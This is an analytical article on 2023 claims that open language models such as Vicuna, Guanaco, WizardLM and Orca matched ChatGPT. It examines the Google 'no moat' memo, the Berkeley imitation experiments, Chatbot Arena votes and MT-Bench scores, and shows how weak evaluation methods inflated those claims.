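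WizardLM averaged 78% of ChatGPT's score across all 29 skills. If that is a simple average, and WizardLM scored 90% or more on 17 skills as claimed, then it averaged at most 61% on the other 12. The 17 skills contribute at least 1,530 points to a total of 2,262 (29 times 78), which leaves at most 732 for the rest. An average of 61% is a poor result for a working assistant. For comparison, GPT-4 had given the untuned LLaMA about 74% of the points it gave Vicuna on the Vicuna benchmark, though the two scales differ.

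Ten human annotators also compared the models, and they preferred WizardLM's answer in 28.0% of cases and ChatGPT's in 40.8%. ChatGPT's lead was much smaller than GPT-4's lead over LIMA. WizardLM's abstract reports that the annotators preferred WizardLM on the most difficult questions, but GPT-4's ratings on those questions differed from theirs. It is hard to know which judge to trust, because people are most likely to miss errors on difficult questions and GPT-4 is also least reliable on them.

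The team acknowledged that WizardLM still lagged behind ChatGPT in some respects, that both kinds of judging might be unreliable, and that its test set might not represent other uses. The abstract of the conference version, *WizardLM* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), no longer mentioned ChatGPT and named only Alpaca and Vicuna as models that WizardLM outperformed. Before that, a blog post, *Model* (Park, 2023), had repeated the team's claim that a larger version of WizardLM reached 97.8% of ChatGPT's performance. Guanaco 33B had also scored 97.8%, but on the Vicuna questions, so the match is a coincidence.

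### The Google memo and its chart

By the time LIMA appeared, a leaked memo had brought the earlier claims to a much wider audience. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May 2023 as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, and reported that employees had shared the memo thousands of times inside the company. The Next Platform, a trade publication, called it "fascinating reading" and urged readers to look at it before it disappeared.

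Sernau argued that open models were overtaking both Google and OpenAI. He wrote that Google's models still had a slight edge in quality, but that the gap was "closing astonishingly quickly". He illustrated this with a chart from the Vicuna announcement. Willison (2023) noted in *Leaked Google document* that Sernau had added labels showing two weeks between the releases of LLaMA and Alpaca and one week between those of Alpaca and Vicuna.

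The figures on the chart come from LMSYS's four pairings, but GPT-4 had never compared LLaMA, Alpaca or Bard with ChatGPT. It had compared each of them with Vicuna. The percentages match what one gets by linking two ratios. LLaMA's total was 73.9% of Vicuna's, and Vicuna's was 92.1% of ChatGPT's, so LLaMA gets 0.739 × 0.921, or 68%. This treats Vicuna's grade as fixed, although it varied with the opponent. Dividing each model's total directly by ChatGPT's 693 gives a different picture:

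| Model | Percentage on the chart | Total divided by ChatGPT's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 68% | 74% |
| Alpaca-13B | 76% | 84% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92% | 92% |
| Bard | 93% | 96% |

Neither column is a sound measurement, but Vicuna scores 24 points higher than LLaMA in one and 18 points higher in the other, and the gap between Vicuna and Bard grows from one point to four.

Sernau's timeline also gives the wrong date for Vicuna, 19 March. LMSYS announced it on 30 March, 17 days after Alpaca and nearly five weeks after LLaMA's launch.

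Even with correct dates and better grades, the chart would be a poor guide to how quickly open models would improve afterwards, which is what Sernau needed it to show. Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B are both fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-13B, so the rise from 68% to 92% measures how much better a text predictor scores once someone has taught it to act as an assistant. A developer can get most of that gain only once per base model.

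In the timeline at the end of the memo, Sernau put "parity" with Bard in quotation marks and called the evaluation method "suspect". But in the main argument, he described the best open models as "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" without that caveat.

He also cited two tests with human judges. OpenAssistant's result was 48.3% against 51.7%. In the other test, people preferred the answer from Koala, a chatbot built at Berkeley, or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau wrote in his heading for Koala that real humans couldn't tell the difference, but he also noted that ChatGPT still had a slight edge. As with LIMA, the Koala figure is a win-or-tie rate, so passing 50% does not establish parity.

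### Conclusions for business and policy

The memo's business argument depended heavily on the quality of open models. Sernau did not expect people to pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable, and he advised Google to publish the weights of its small models and work with outside developers. He thought giant models were slowing Google down, because developers could use LoRA, the adapter method that QLoRA builds on, to improve small ones cheaply and often. Other parts of his case did not depend on parity, since a company that wants to keep its data private or adapt a model to its own needs may choose an open model even if it is clearly worse than ChatGPT.

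Outside Google, TechTalks' *How open-source LLMs are challenging OpenAI, Google, and Microsoft* (2023) concluded that big companies could not monopolise the market, though cloud-based models would still find customers. Schneier and Waldo's Slate article *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter* (2023) treated the work on LLaMA as a sign of the technology's future, with models small enough to create and run on a laptop.

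The consequences for policy were potentially large. Sernau called companies' control over the use of their models a "fiction", since anyone with a forbidden purpose could pick a free alternative. dbt Labs' *Is OSS the future of AI?*, a newsletter from a data software company, asked whether open-source AI could be regulated at all if the cutting edge consisted of small custom layers that communities traded among themselves. This worry partly holds even without parity, because a model much worse than GPT-4 can still be useful for spam. But a regulator who can't control open models loses much more if those models are at the cutting edge.

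The newsletter's writer traced the chart to its source, which few readers seem to have done. He pasted two of the published answers to a Vicuna question into a chatbot, asked for grades, and got 6 and 9 out of 10. He found the method "problematic as a place from which to assert truth". He still called the improvement over three weeks very impressive, although this method was the only evidence for the size of the improvement.

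Several informed readers rejected the memo's conclusions. Patel and Ahmad wrote above the text that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. In a July interview with The Verge that TechYes reposted, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group that builds open AI tools, agreed that technical advantages were eroding but expected the advantages in business and resources to last. MIT Technology Review (2023) pointed out that the open boom depended on large companies sharing their work, which they could stop doing. This objection is strong because Vicuna needed Meta's base model and ChatGPT's answers. The same article nonetheless said the open models "(almost) match" those of the big firms.

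### Where Vicuna's asterisk went

LMSYS warned prominently in the original Vicuna post that its evaluation was unscientific. The asterisk for this warning appeared in the title, summary and chart caption, and the team later added a link to its more careful study.

LMSYS itself was the first to drop the asterisk. The front page of *FastChat*, the software it released with Vicuna, gave the title with a plain 90%. MBZUAI had also left out the warning. LIMA's list of references keeps the asterisk in the title but has no note to explain it. Futurepedia, a directory of AI products, did the same, and its description credited Vicuna with more than 90% of the quality of "Google Gemini". Google later renamed Bard as Gemini, and the entry seems to have been updated to match, so it describes a comparison that never took place.

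The press also misreported LIMA's result within days. The Decoder's *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level* reported that evaluators preferred LIMA's answers to GPT-4's 43% of the time, over 200 examples. The correct figures were 18% and 300. The article passed on the researchers' warnings about robustness, but its headline contradicted them. According to Analytics India Magazine, Yann LeCun, Meta's AI chief, also described LIMA as on par with GPT-4 and Bard. Raschka was more careful about LIMA in *LLM Tuning & Dataset Perspectives*, where he said it might be a game-changer for people who wanted to build capable models from little data. For Guanaco, he repeated the 99.3% without its margin of error, as did The Decoder's *Guanaco is a ChatGPT competitor trained on a single GPU*, which at least mentioned that GPT-4 had been the judge.

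By July the claim went further than anything the developers had written. *Mini-Giants* (2023), a survey of small language models, credited models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer with performance "comparable or better than ChatGPT / GPT-4". Vicuna's team had claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality for a 13-billion-parameter model, and LIMA, with 65 billion parameters, had lost to GPT-4 in most comparisons.

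Most of what is wrong with the headline numbers can be worked out from the developers' own papers, so it would be unfair to say they hid the weaknesses of their tests. But they chose which numbers to put in titles and abstracts, and they could have chosen differently. Zhou and colleagues, for example, could have written "GPT-4 won 57% and LIMA won 18%", which is as short as the sentence they used.

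In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) said that claims like Vicuna's had led many people to believe the top AI companies would soon have no competitive advantage. They cited the memo as an example of this belief, and they too quoted Vicuna's 90% figure without its asterisk. They trained their own imitation models to test whether the belief was justified.

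## The Berkeley imitation experiments and Orca's reply (May and June 2023)

The Berkeley researchers had made their own parity claim. In April, *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) introduced a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B, partly on users' conversations with ChatGPT. The Google memo later cited the chatbot's results against ChatGPT. The team suggested that better training data might help open models more than greater size. They also warned that small models may pick up larger models' confident style before their accuracy.

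The seven members of the Koala team and one new colleague then studied that problem directly and came to nearly the opposite view of data and size. They released their results in May as *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). The version they presented at the ICLR conference in 2024 added a mathematics benchmark and a summarisation task, and softened some of the wording.

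### Training the copies

The team distinguished two goals. Broad imitation tries to copy ChatGPT's behaviour on every kind of request, as Alpaca and Vicuna did. Local imitation tries to copy it on a single task. For broad imitation, the team collected ChatGPT's answers from three public sources:

- about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, after removing duplicates and text in other languages
- about 27,000 answers from HC3, a collection that sets human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions side by side
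- about 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord

For local imitation, the Berkeley researchers chose Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions. They gave ChatGPT a few examples at a time and had it write 6,000 similar questions with answers. For the summarisation task, ChatGPT summarised 200,000 passages.

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters) and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. They also varied the amount of broad imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Because they changed the data and the base model separately, they could see which of them improved the results. This was the main advance over the earlier parity claims, each of which was based on one or two finished chatbots.

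About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The team sensibly left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not check the answers reliably, but this removed a subject in which ChatGPT was far ahead. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, and the team also ran four benchmarks on which answers are scored as right or wrong: MMLU, Natural Questions, HumanEval and GSM8K.

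### High ratings, flat benchmark scores

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. ChatGPT therefore won about 30% of the comparisons, and the imitation model won more often only if ties made up less than about 40%. The paper does not give the number of ties. Even so, the result is at least as favourable as the ones that had impressed readers of the Google memo, and the researchers wrote that it surprised them.

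GPT-4's judgments followed the same trends. Gudibande and colleagues describe its preference for ChatGPT as slightly larger than the crowd workers', but the difference looks bigger in the charts, which extend only to 40% and 50% for GPT-4's win-or-tie rates and to 80% for the crowd workers'.

More imitation data barely changed the ratings after the first few million tokens. On the four benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed flat or fell as the team added data, and it remained far below ChatGPT's. A larger base model improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores.

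The results for individual tasks depended heavily on the kind of training data. Natural Questions is scored by the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. News summaries are scored by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad | 10 | 28.7 |
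| LLaMA 7B | Local | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | Local | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

Broad imitation lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 15. Local imitation raised it to 27, which closed 7 of the 11 points between the base model and ChatGPT. With the same imitation data, the larger LLaMA scored five points higher than the smaller one. On the summaries, broad imitation closed about a quarter of the larger model's gap. This later result makes the paper's general statement that broad imitation brought no improvement on any benchmark too strong.

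The 6,000 questions probably did not teach LLaMA many of the facts in the test. Touvron and colleagues had found that the untuned 13-billion-parameter model scored 20.1% on Natural Questions with no examples in the prompt, 28.1% with five and 31.9% with 64. Examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, so LLaMA must already have had the knowledge to answer the additional questions it got right. Local imitation probably taught it to give the short answers that the benchmark rewards.

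By the same reasoning, accuracy may have fallen after broad imitation without the model losing knowledge. A model that has learned to write like ChatGPT may give a correct answer in a full sentence and get no credit for it. The team tried to prevent this with a prompt that gave three examples and asked for one or two words, but accuracy still fell as they added data. So some of the decline is probably real, but an exact-match score is a poor way to measure how much knowledge a chatbot has lost.

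### Style and content

To find out why people rated the models so highly, the team measured how closely the models' answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. For each prompt, they compared a model's answer with one from ChatGPT. They also compared two ChatGPT answers with each other to get a rough ceiling on similarity, since ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary.

| Measure | LLaMA, untuned | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
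|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Words shared with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

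The imitation model had learned ChatGPT's authoritative tone by 20 million tokens, and by 150 million it used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT. On most of these style measures, the largest change came in the first 20 million tokens, and the crowd workers' ratings also levelled off early. This fits the team's explanation that people were responding to style, although the use of lists kept rising after the ratings had levelled off.

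One pair of answers, to a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, illustrates how style can hide errors. Both methods train a program by trial and error. REINFORCE adjusts the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, according to the total reward that follows. That total varies widely between attempts, which makes learning noisy. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The policy, now called the actor, learns from whether an action turned out better or worse than the critic's estimate, which reduces the noise.

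ChatGPT's answer had an overview, three numbered points and a closing summary. It correctly explained that the critic reduces the variance of the updates. Its first point, about using networks to approximate the policy, is not really a difference between the methods, but the answer is mostly right.

The imitation model's answer has the same structure, with an overview, four bullet points and a summary. Its opening sentence is reasonable, but every bullet point contains a serious error:

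- It credits REINFORCE with a separate critic for each action, but basic REINFORCE has no critic.
- It also credits REINFORCE with a separate actor for each action, when there is only one policy.
- It claims that actor-critic methods learn "the policy and actor simultaneously", as if these were two things. The actor is the policy.
- It contrasts an "optimistic estimate" in actor-critic methods with the critic's estimate in REINFORCE, which again does not exist.

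A crowd worker who had never studied reinforcement learning would be unlikely to notice any of this, because both answers use the right vocabulary and sound equally confident.

The example shows that such errors can happen, but not how often raters preferred answers containing them. Because the ratings conflicted with the benchmarks, Gudibande and colleagues inferred that raters were missing errors. They don't report having experts check the same answers. Another explanation is that the imitation models were close to ChatGPT on many everyday requests. In a sample of 50 ShareGPT requests the team examined, 31% asked for a piece of writing and only 16% were general questions. A model can write a decent email without knowing the facts that an exam tests. Both explanations are probably partly true, and either alone would make a high preference rate poor evidence of equal ability.

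### The case for better base models

The Berkeley team argued from these results that a model gets most of its knowledge and skill from its first stage of training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on what it already has. The same idea had made Zhou and colleagues optimistic about LIMA, but the Berkeley team concluded that if LLaMA lacks an ability that ChatGPT has, fine-tuning on a modest set of ChatGPT's answers will not supply it.

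This is plausible because Meta trained LLaMA-13B on a trillion tokens, about 6,700 times the size of the largest imitation set in the study. The paper adds that imitating a better-informed model could do harm, because a base model trained on answers containing facts it does not know may learn to guess confidently. OpenAI researcher John Schulman had given a similar warning, according to The Decoder's *Open-source language models are no match for GPT-4 and co, study says*. That headline names the wrong model, because the study compared the imitation models with ChatGPT and used GPT-4 only as a judge.

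Gudibande and colleagues concluded that building better base models was the "higher leverage action" for open-source developers. For business, this reversed much of the Google memo's argument. A company that could train a stronger base model would keep its advantage, while one that relied on fine-tuning someone else's model with private data would be easier to copy. They also pointed out that a group with an equally good base model could cheaply imitate a competitor's style and behaviour. The advantage would therefore last only as long as the best base models stayed private.

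Describing better base models as higher "leverage" leaves out their cost. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters helped more than adding imitation data, but Meta had paid to train both base models, and a group with Alpaca's budget could not have trained either. The advice made sense for the open-source community as a whole and for companies like Meta, but most people fine-tuning LLaMA could not act on it.

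The first version of the paper called imitation "a false promise" in both its title and abstract, though it said an "unwieldy amount of imitation data" might close the gap. The conference version kept the title, but its abstract fits the evidence better. It said imitation taught models to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs but fell short of its full promise.

### How well the conclusion holds up

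The paper lists several reasons why its findings might mislead. One is that ChatGPT's training data, which OpenAI had not disclosed, might have included the benchmark questions. That would raise ChatGPT's scores and exaggerate the gap.

Later tests suggest that this effect was too small to matter much. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Several families of open models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but GPT models showed little or no drop. For MMLU, *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that contamination had little effect on scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) estimated that contamination raised more recent models' scores by three to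 five percentage points, depending on the subject area. None of these studies tested the exact model the Berkeley team used. But GPT-3.5 led LLaMA-13B by 23 points on MMLU, so subtracting even five points would leave most of the gap. Contamination of ChatGPT also cannot explain why the imitation models failed to improve on their own base models.

The team also noted that they had trained only on ChatGPT's answers, without reinforcement learning. They could, for example, have used ChatGPT to judge their model's answers and trained on those judgments. OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT suggests that people would have liked the resulting answers more. People already rated the imitation models' answers highly, and it is less clear that this training would have improved the models' mathematics or factual knowledge.

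The team's use of only simple ways of collecting data is a more serious problem, because other groups got better results from similar sources. In June, LMSYS published MMLU scores for versions of Vicuna in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. LLaMA-7B's score rose with the amount of ShareGPT data used to train it, from 35.2 before training to 37.3 with a small selection of 4.8 million tokens, 44.1 with 184 million and 47.1 with 370 million. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 47.0 to 52.1. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0, so Vicuna-13B closed a little over a fifth of the gap between LLaMA-13B and GPT-3.5.

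Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on 12 different datasets and some mixtures of them. Some of their results, in percent correct:

| Fine-tuning data | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 |
| Alpaca's data | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
| Human-written step-by-step reasoning | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 |
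| Mixture of human and GPT data | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 |
| *ChatGPT, for comparison* | 67.9 | 76.0 | 88.4 |

Training on ShareGPT conversations improved all three scores and nearly doubled the one for mathematics, while training on Alpaca's data lowered the mathematics score. Wang and colleagues responded to the Berkeley paper by name. They agreed that existing data did not bring open models close to the best proprietary ones, but argued that imitation could bring significant gains if the data covered enough skills. Their table supports both points. It also suggests that most of the mixture's gain in mathematics came from human-written reasoning, since training on that data without any of ChatGPT's answers produced almost the same score.

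It is unclear why the Berkeley team saw no such gains from ShareGPT, but their training settings may be part of the reason. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves a model's weights, and developers usually set it lower for fine-tuning than for the original training to avoid damaging what the model has learned. The Berkeley team reported a maximum rate of 0.002, nearly seven times the 0.0003 that Touvron and colleagues used to train the two smaller LLaMA models from scratch. If that figure is not a misprint, the fine-tuning could have damaged the base model's knowledge and hidden any benefit from the data.

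The learning rate schedule could also have distorted the comparison between small and large datasets. The team raised the rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, and each step covered 32 blocks of 2,048 tokens, or about 65,500 tokens. One pass through 20 million tokens takes only about 305 steps, so the rate would have stayed below a third of its maximum. A pass through 150 million tokens would have reached the full rate and continued there for nearly 1,300 steps. If the team used the same schedule for every run, the models with more imitation data also trained at higher rates, and training on the 6,000 short examples for local imitation used very low rates. The paper does not discuss this possibility, and its results don't show how much it mattered.

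The last weakness concerns the paper's positive advice. The experiments tested larger base models, and the team treated size as a stand-in for quality. The smallest model, GPT-2, also came from a different developer and an earlier generation, so its low scores were not due to size alone. Wang and colleagues provide a better test, because they fine-tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of data:

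| Base model | Tokens in original training | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 32.6 | 13.5 | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 34.8 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 25.0 | 38.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 37.0 | 45.7 |

When size and fine-tuning data were nearly the same, models trained on more text did much better. LLaMA-2, Meta's next base model, even scored slightly higher than the older LLaMA-13B, which averaged 45.2 after the same fine-tuning. The four models differ in other ways, such as the quality of their training text, but the result still strongly supports the Berkeley team's advice. Their claim that broad imitation improves almost nothing has held up less well.

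### Orca: imitating explanations

In June, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) accepted much of the Berkeley criticism in *Orca* but rejected the idea that imitation had reached its limit. They agreed that small models had been learning the style of large ones and not their reasoning, and that weak tests had exaggerated the small models' ability. They blamed the earlier training datasets, which were small and repetitive and gave short answers without the reasoning behind them.

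Their remedy was to collect explanations on a much larger scale:

1. They took millions of requests from FLAN v2, the collection of mostly academic tasks that Dettmers and colleagues had also tried.
2. They added one of 16 system messages, which are general instructions that come before a request. Some of these asked the model to think step by step and justify its answer.
3. They collected about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4.
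4. They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on ChatGPT's answers first and then on GPT-4's, which were usually more complex.

Orca's dataset was more than 50 times as large as the Berkeley team's broad dataset, which contained fewer than 100,000 examples. It came close to the "unwieldy amount" mentioned in the first version of the Berkeley paper as a possible way to close the gap.

The main parity claim concerned Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks that mostly test reasoning. Orca averaged 49.7%, compared with 48.9% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Vicuna-13B and 67.4% for GPT-4. These scores were better evidence than a preference score because a confident tone could not raise them.

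But this parity depended on how the Microsoft team prompted the models, which got no worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step. When Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT three worked examples with reasoning, it scored 66.1% on Big-Bench Hard. Under the same conditions, a LLaMA-13B tuned on ShareGPT, much like Vicuna, scored 40.4%, and the untuned LLaMA-13B scored 39.3%. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the Microsoft test considerably understated ChatGPT's ability and that Vicuna was better at reasoning than its 23.3% implies. Orca matched ChatGPT when both answered without examples or step-by-step prompting, which is a narrower achievement than matching its reasoning ability.

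Orca trailed ChatGPT on other tests. On AGIEval, a collection of questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT, it averaged 41.7% to ChatGPT's 47.2%. Choosing the best system message reduced the gap to about four points. Orca did far better than Vicuna, which scored 29.3%. When GPT-4 graded open-ended answers, Orca earned about 95% of ChatGPT's score, but this ratio has the same weaknesses as Vicuna's 92%.

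The comparison with Vicuna also cannot show that explanations made the difference, because Orca had more data, different requests, longer answers to learn from and a stronger teacher in GPT-4. The training tasks in FLAN v2 and the tests in Big-Bench Hard and AGIEval mostly have definite answers, so Orca's result may partly reflect the same kind of match between training and test that helped the Berkeley team's local models. Wang and colleagues' mathematics results for step-by-step reasoning make Microsoft's explanation more believable, although people wrote the reasoning in that dataset.

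Orca therefore contradicts the strongest reading of the Berkeley paper, that imitation can teach only style, but it is consistent with the more careful claim that broad imitation would need far more data and variety. Imitation also remained expensive, since few independent groups could easily collect millions of answers from OpenAI's models.

Outsiders could not check the scores when the paper appeared because Microsoft did not release Orca's weights with it. The team wrote that they were working with lawyers to publish the difference between Orca's weights and LLaMA's. Until then, other researchers could test the method only by collecting a similar dataset and training their own model. Vicuna's developers had made weaker claims on weaker evidence, but anyone could run and test their model.

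## The same models under user votes and wider benchmarks (May and June 2023)

Two of the institutions behind the early claims soon tested open models more thoroughly. LMSYS, which had released Vicuna in March, set up Chatbot Arena and rated Vicuna there against competitors. In June it published a set of questions harder than the 80 behind the 92% figure. Researchers at the University of Washington, where Guanaco came from, worked with the Allen Institute for AI on a much wider study.

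### Blind votes

On the Arena, a visitor types any request and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for one, for a tie, or against both. The site reveals the names only after the vote, and LMSYS ignored votes cast once the names were visible. Developers therefore did not control the questions or the votes, and voters could not favor a model because of its name.

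LMSYS published its first ratings on 3 May, after one week and about 4,700 user votes. Vicuna-13B ranked first of nine open models with 1169, ahead of Koala (1082), OpenAssistant's Pythia model (1065) and Alpaca-13B (1008). Vicuna's 161-point lead over Alpaca means it should win about 72% of their matches, counting each tie as half a win. GPT-4 had favored Vicuna more strongly than users did, preferring it to Alpaca on more than 90% of questions in March.

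Vicuna's developers ran the site that ranked Vicuna first, but another group got the same order. In Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?*, raters from the data company Scale AI compared four of the nine models on 327 prompts. Vicuna again came first (1140), followed by Koala (1073), OpenAssistant's model (986) and Dolly, a chatbot from the software company Databricks (802). The margins of error for Vicuna and Koala overlapped, and the raters called 96 of the 327 comparisons between those two a tie. Like the first Arena table, this test included no proprietary assistant, so it could not show whether any open model was close to ChatGPT.

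On 10 May, LMSYS added GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Anthropic's Claude to the Arena table, and all three rated above every open model. GPT-4 had 1274, Claude 1224, GPT-3.5-turbo 1155 and Vicuna 1083. LMSYS called the gap "substantial". Vicuna's rating had fallen 86 points in a week, although the model was no worse, because the open models were now losing matches to stronger opponents.

Excluding ties, GPT-4 won 82% of its matches against Vicuna and 79% against GPT-3.5-turbo, so by this measure alone Vicuna and GPT-3.5-turbo looked nearly equal. These percentages probably rest on few votes. GPT-4 and Claude had played only 66 matches that did not end in a tie, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

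### What the June ratings predict

By 19 June the Arena had collected about 42,000 votes on 20 models. The table below shows LMSYS's published ratings alongside the earlier results for the same model families. The last column applies the rating formula.

| Model | Earlier result against ChatGPT | June rating | Expected wins against GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | – | 1130 | – |
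| Guanaco-33B | 97.8% of its score, with GPT-4 as judge | 1065 | 41% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92% of its score, with GPT-4 as judge | 1061 | 40% |
| Koala-13B | Preferred or tied more than half the time, with human judges | 992 | 31% |
| OpenAssistant Pythia-12B | Won 48.3% of untied comparisons, with human judges | 924 | 23% |

With a deficit of 69 points, Vicuna should win about 40% of matches. This estimate barely changed as votes came in, staying at 40% with the 10 May ratings and falling to 37% with those of 25 May.

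An expected share of 40% is a clear defeat, but it agrees quite well with LMSYS's own data from March, when GPT-4 graded ChatGPT higher on 44 of the 80 questions (55%). That count was a better guide to the Arena vote than the 92% figure.

Arena votes contradicted the *QLoRA* paper's ranking of Guanaco-33B above ChatGPT but supported its estimate of how often Guanaco would beat GPT-4. The paper's paid raters had put Guanaco-33B 93 points ahead of ChatGPT, which implies that it would win 63% of comparisons, but Arena users put it 65 points behind. The paper had also given the 33B and 65B versions a 30% chance of beating GPT-4, and the June Arena ratings imply 28% for the 33B version. The paper's raters seem to have underrated ChatGPT more than they overrated Guanaco. The 65B version, which had the 99.3% score, did not yet have an Arena rating.

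OpenAssistant's claim fared worst. Its organisers had reported near-equality with GPT-3.5-turbo from 7,042 human comparisons, a larger sample than most teams had. On the Arena, its Pythia model's rating implied that it would beat GPT-3.5-turbo less than a quarter of the time, and was slightly below Alpaca-13B's. A large number of votes does not guarantee a reliable result if the voters or the prompts are unusual.

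Vicuna's claim to be about as good as Google's Bard held up much better. In late May, Google's PaLM 2, from the model family that then powered Bard, entered the Arena and rated 12 points below Vicuna-13B. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) called this nearly a tie and noted that PaLM 2 had won 53% of their direct matches. Google announced PaLM 2 after the March test, so GPT-4 had graded an older Bard. Part of Vicuna's success came from PaLM 2's refusals to answer. By LMSYS's rough estimate, these accounted for about 31% of PaLM 2's losses to chatbots outside the top four, and casual users tend to penalize a refusal more than a subtle mistake.

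### Harder questions and second turns

In the same post, LMSYS conceded that Arena visitors wrote few difficult prompts and often could not tell which answer to a difficult prompt was better. Its next test, MT-Bench, addressed the first problem by using 80 two-turn questions written by the researchers, ten in each of eight categories. GPT-4 graded the answer to each turn from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average of its 160 grades.

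The second turn depends on the first. In one mathematics question, the first turn is to find f(2) for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and the second is to find a value of x at which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 32 − 18 − 14 = 0, a model that solved the first part can answer the second with x = 2. In a writing question, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

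The results below are from LMSYS, and the last column is simple division. LMSYS did not publish separate scores by turn for every model.

| Model | First turn | Second turn | Overall | Share of GPT-3.5-turbo's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.96 | 9.03 | 8.99 | 113% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.08 | 7.81 | 7.94 | 100% |
| Vicuna-33B | 7.46 | 6.79 | 7.12 | 90% |
| WizardLM-30B | 7.13 | 6.89 | 7.01 | 88% |
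| Guanaco-33B | 6.88 | 6.18 | 6.53 | 82% |
| Guanaco-65B | – | – | 6.41 | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.81 | 5.96 | 6.39 | 80% |
| WizardLM-13B | 7.12 | 5.59 | 6.35 | 80% |
| Koala-13B | 6.08 | 4.63 | 5.35 | 67% |
| Alpaca-13B | – | – | 4.53 | 57% |
| LLaMA-13B, without fine-tuning | – | – | 2.61 | 33% |

Vicuna-13B's score ratio fell from 92% to just over 80%, and Guanaco-65B's fell from 99.3% to 81%. The Vicuna tested here was probably better than the March release. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* notes that LMSYS had by then trained the model on 125,000 conversations instead of 70,000.

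The ratio fell from 92% to 80% largely because bad answers get much lower grades on MT-Bench, so the lower figure does not show that the earlier one was exaggerated. LLaMA-13B without fine-tuning had averaged 6.4 out of 10 on the Vicuna benchmark, but it scored 2.61 on MT-Bench. Vicuna scored 3.78 points higher than LLaMA on MT-Bench, which is 71% of the 5.33-point gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5-turbo. The same calculation with the March grades gives about 70%, so Vicuna's position between its base model and ChatGPT had hardly changed.

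Open models often fell further behind GPT-3.5-turbo in the second turn. Vicuna-13B earned 84% of GPT-3.5-turbo's grade on first turns and 76% on second turns, while WizardLM-13B fell from 88% to 72%. LIMA had shown a similar weakness, losing track of requests within a few exchanges. LMSYS contrasted the open models' drop with the consistency of strong proprietary ones, but WizardLM-30B's grade fell only 0.24 points between turns, less than that of GPT-3.5-turbo (0.26) or Claude (0.50).

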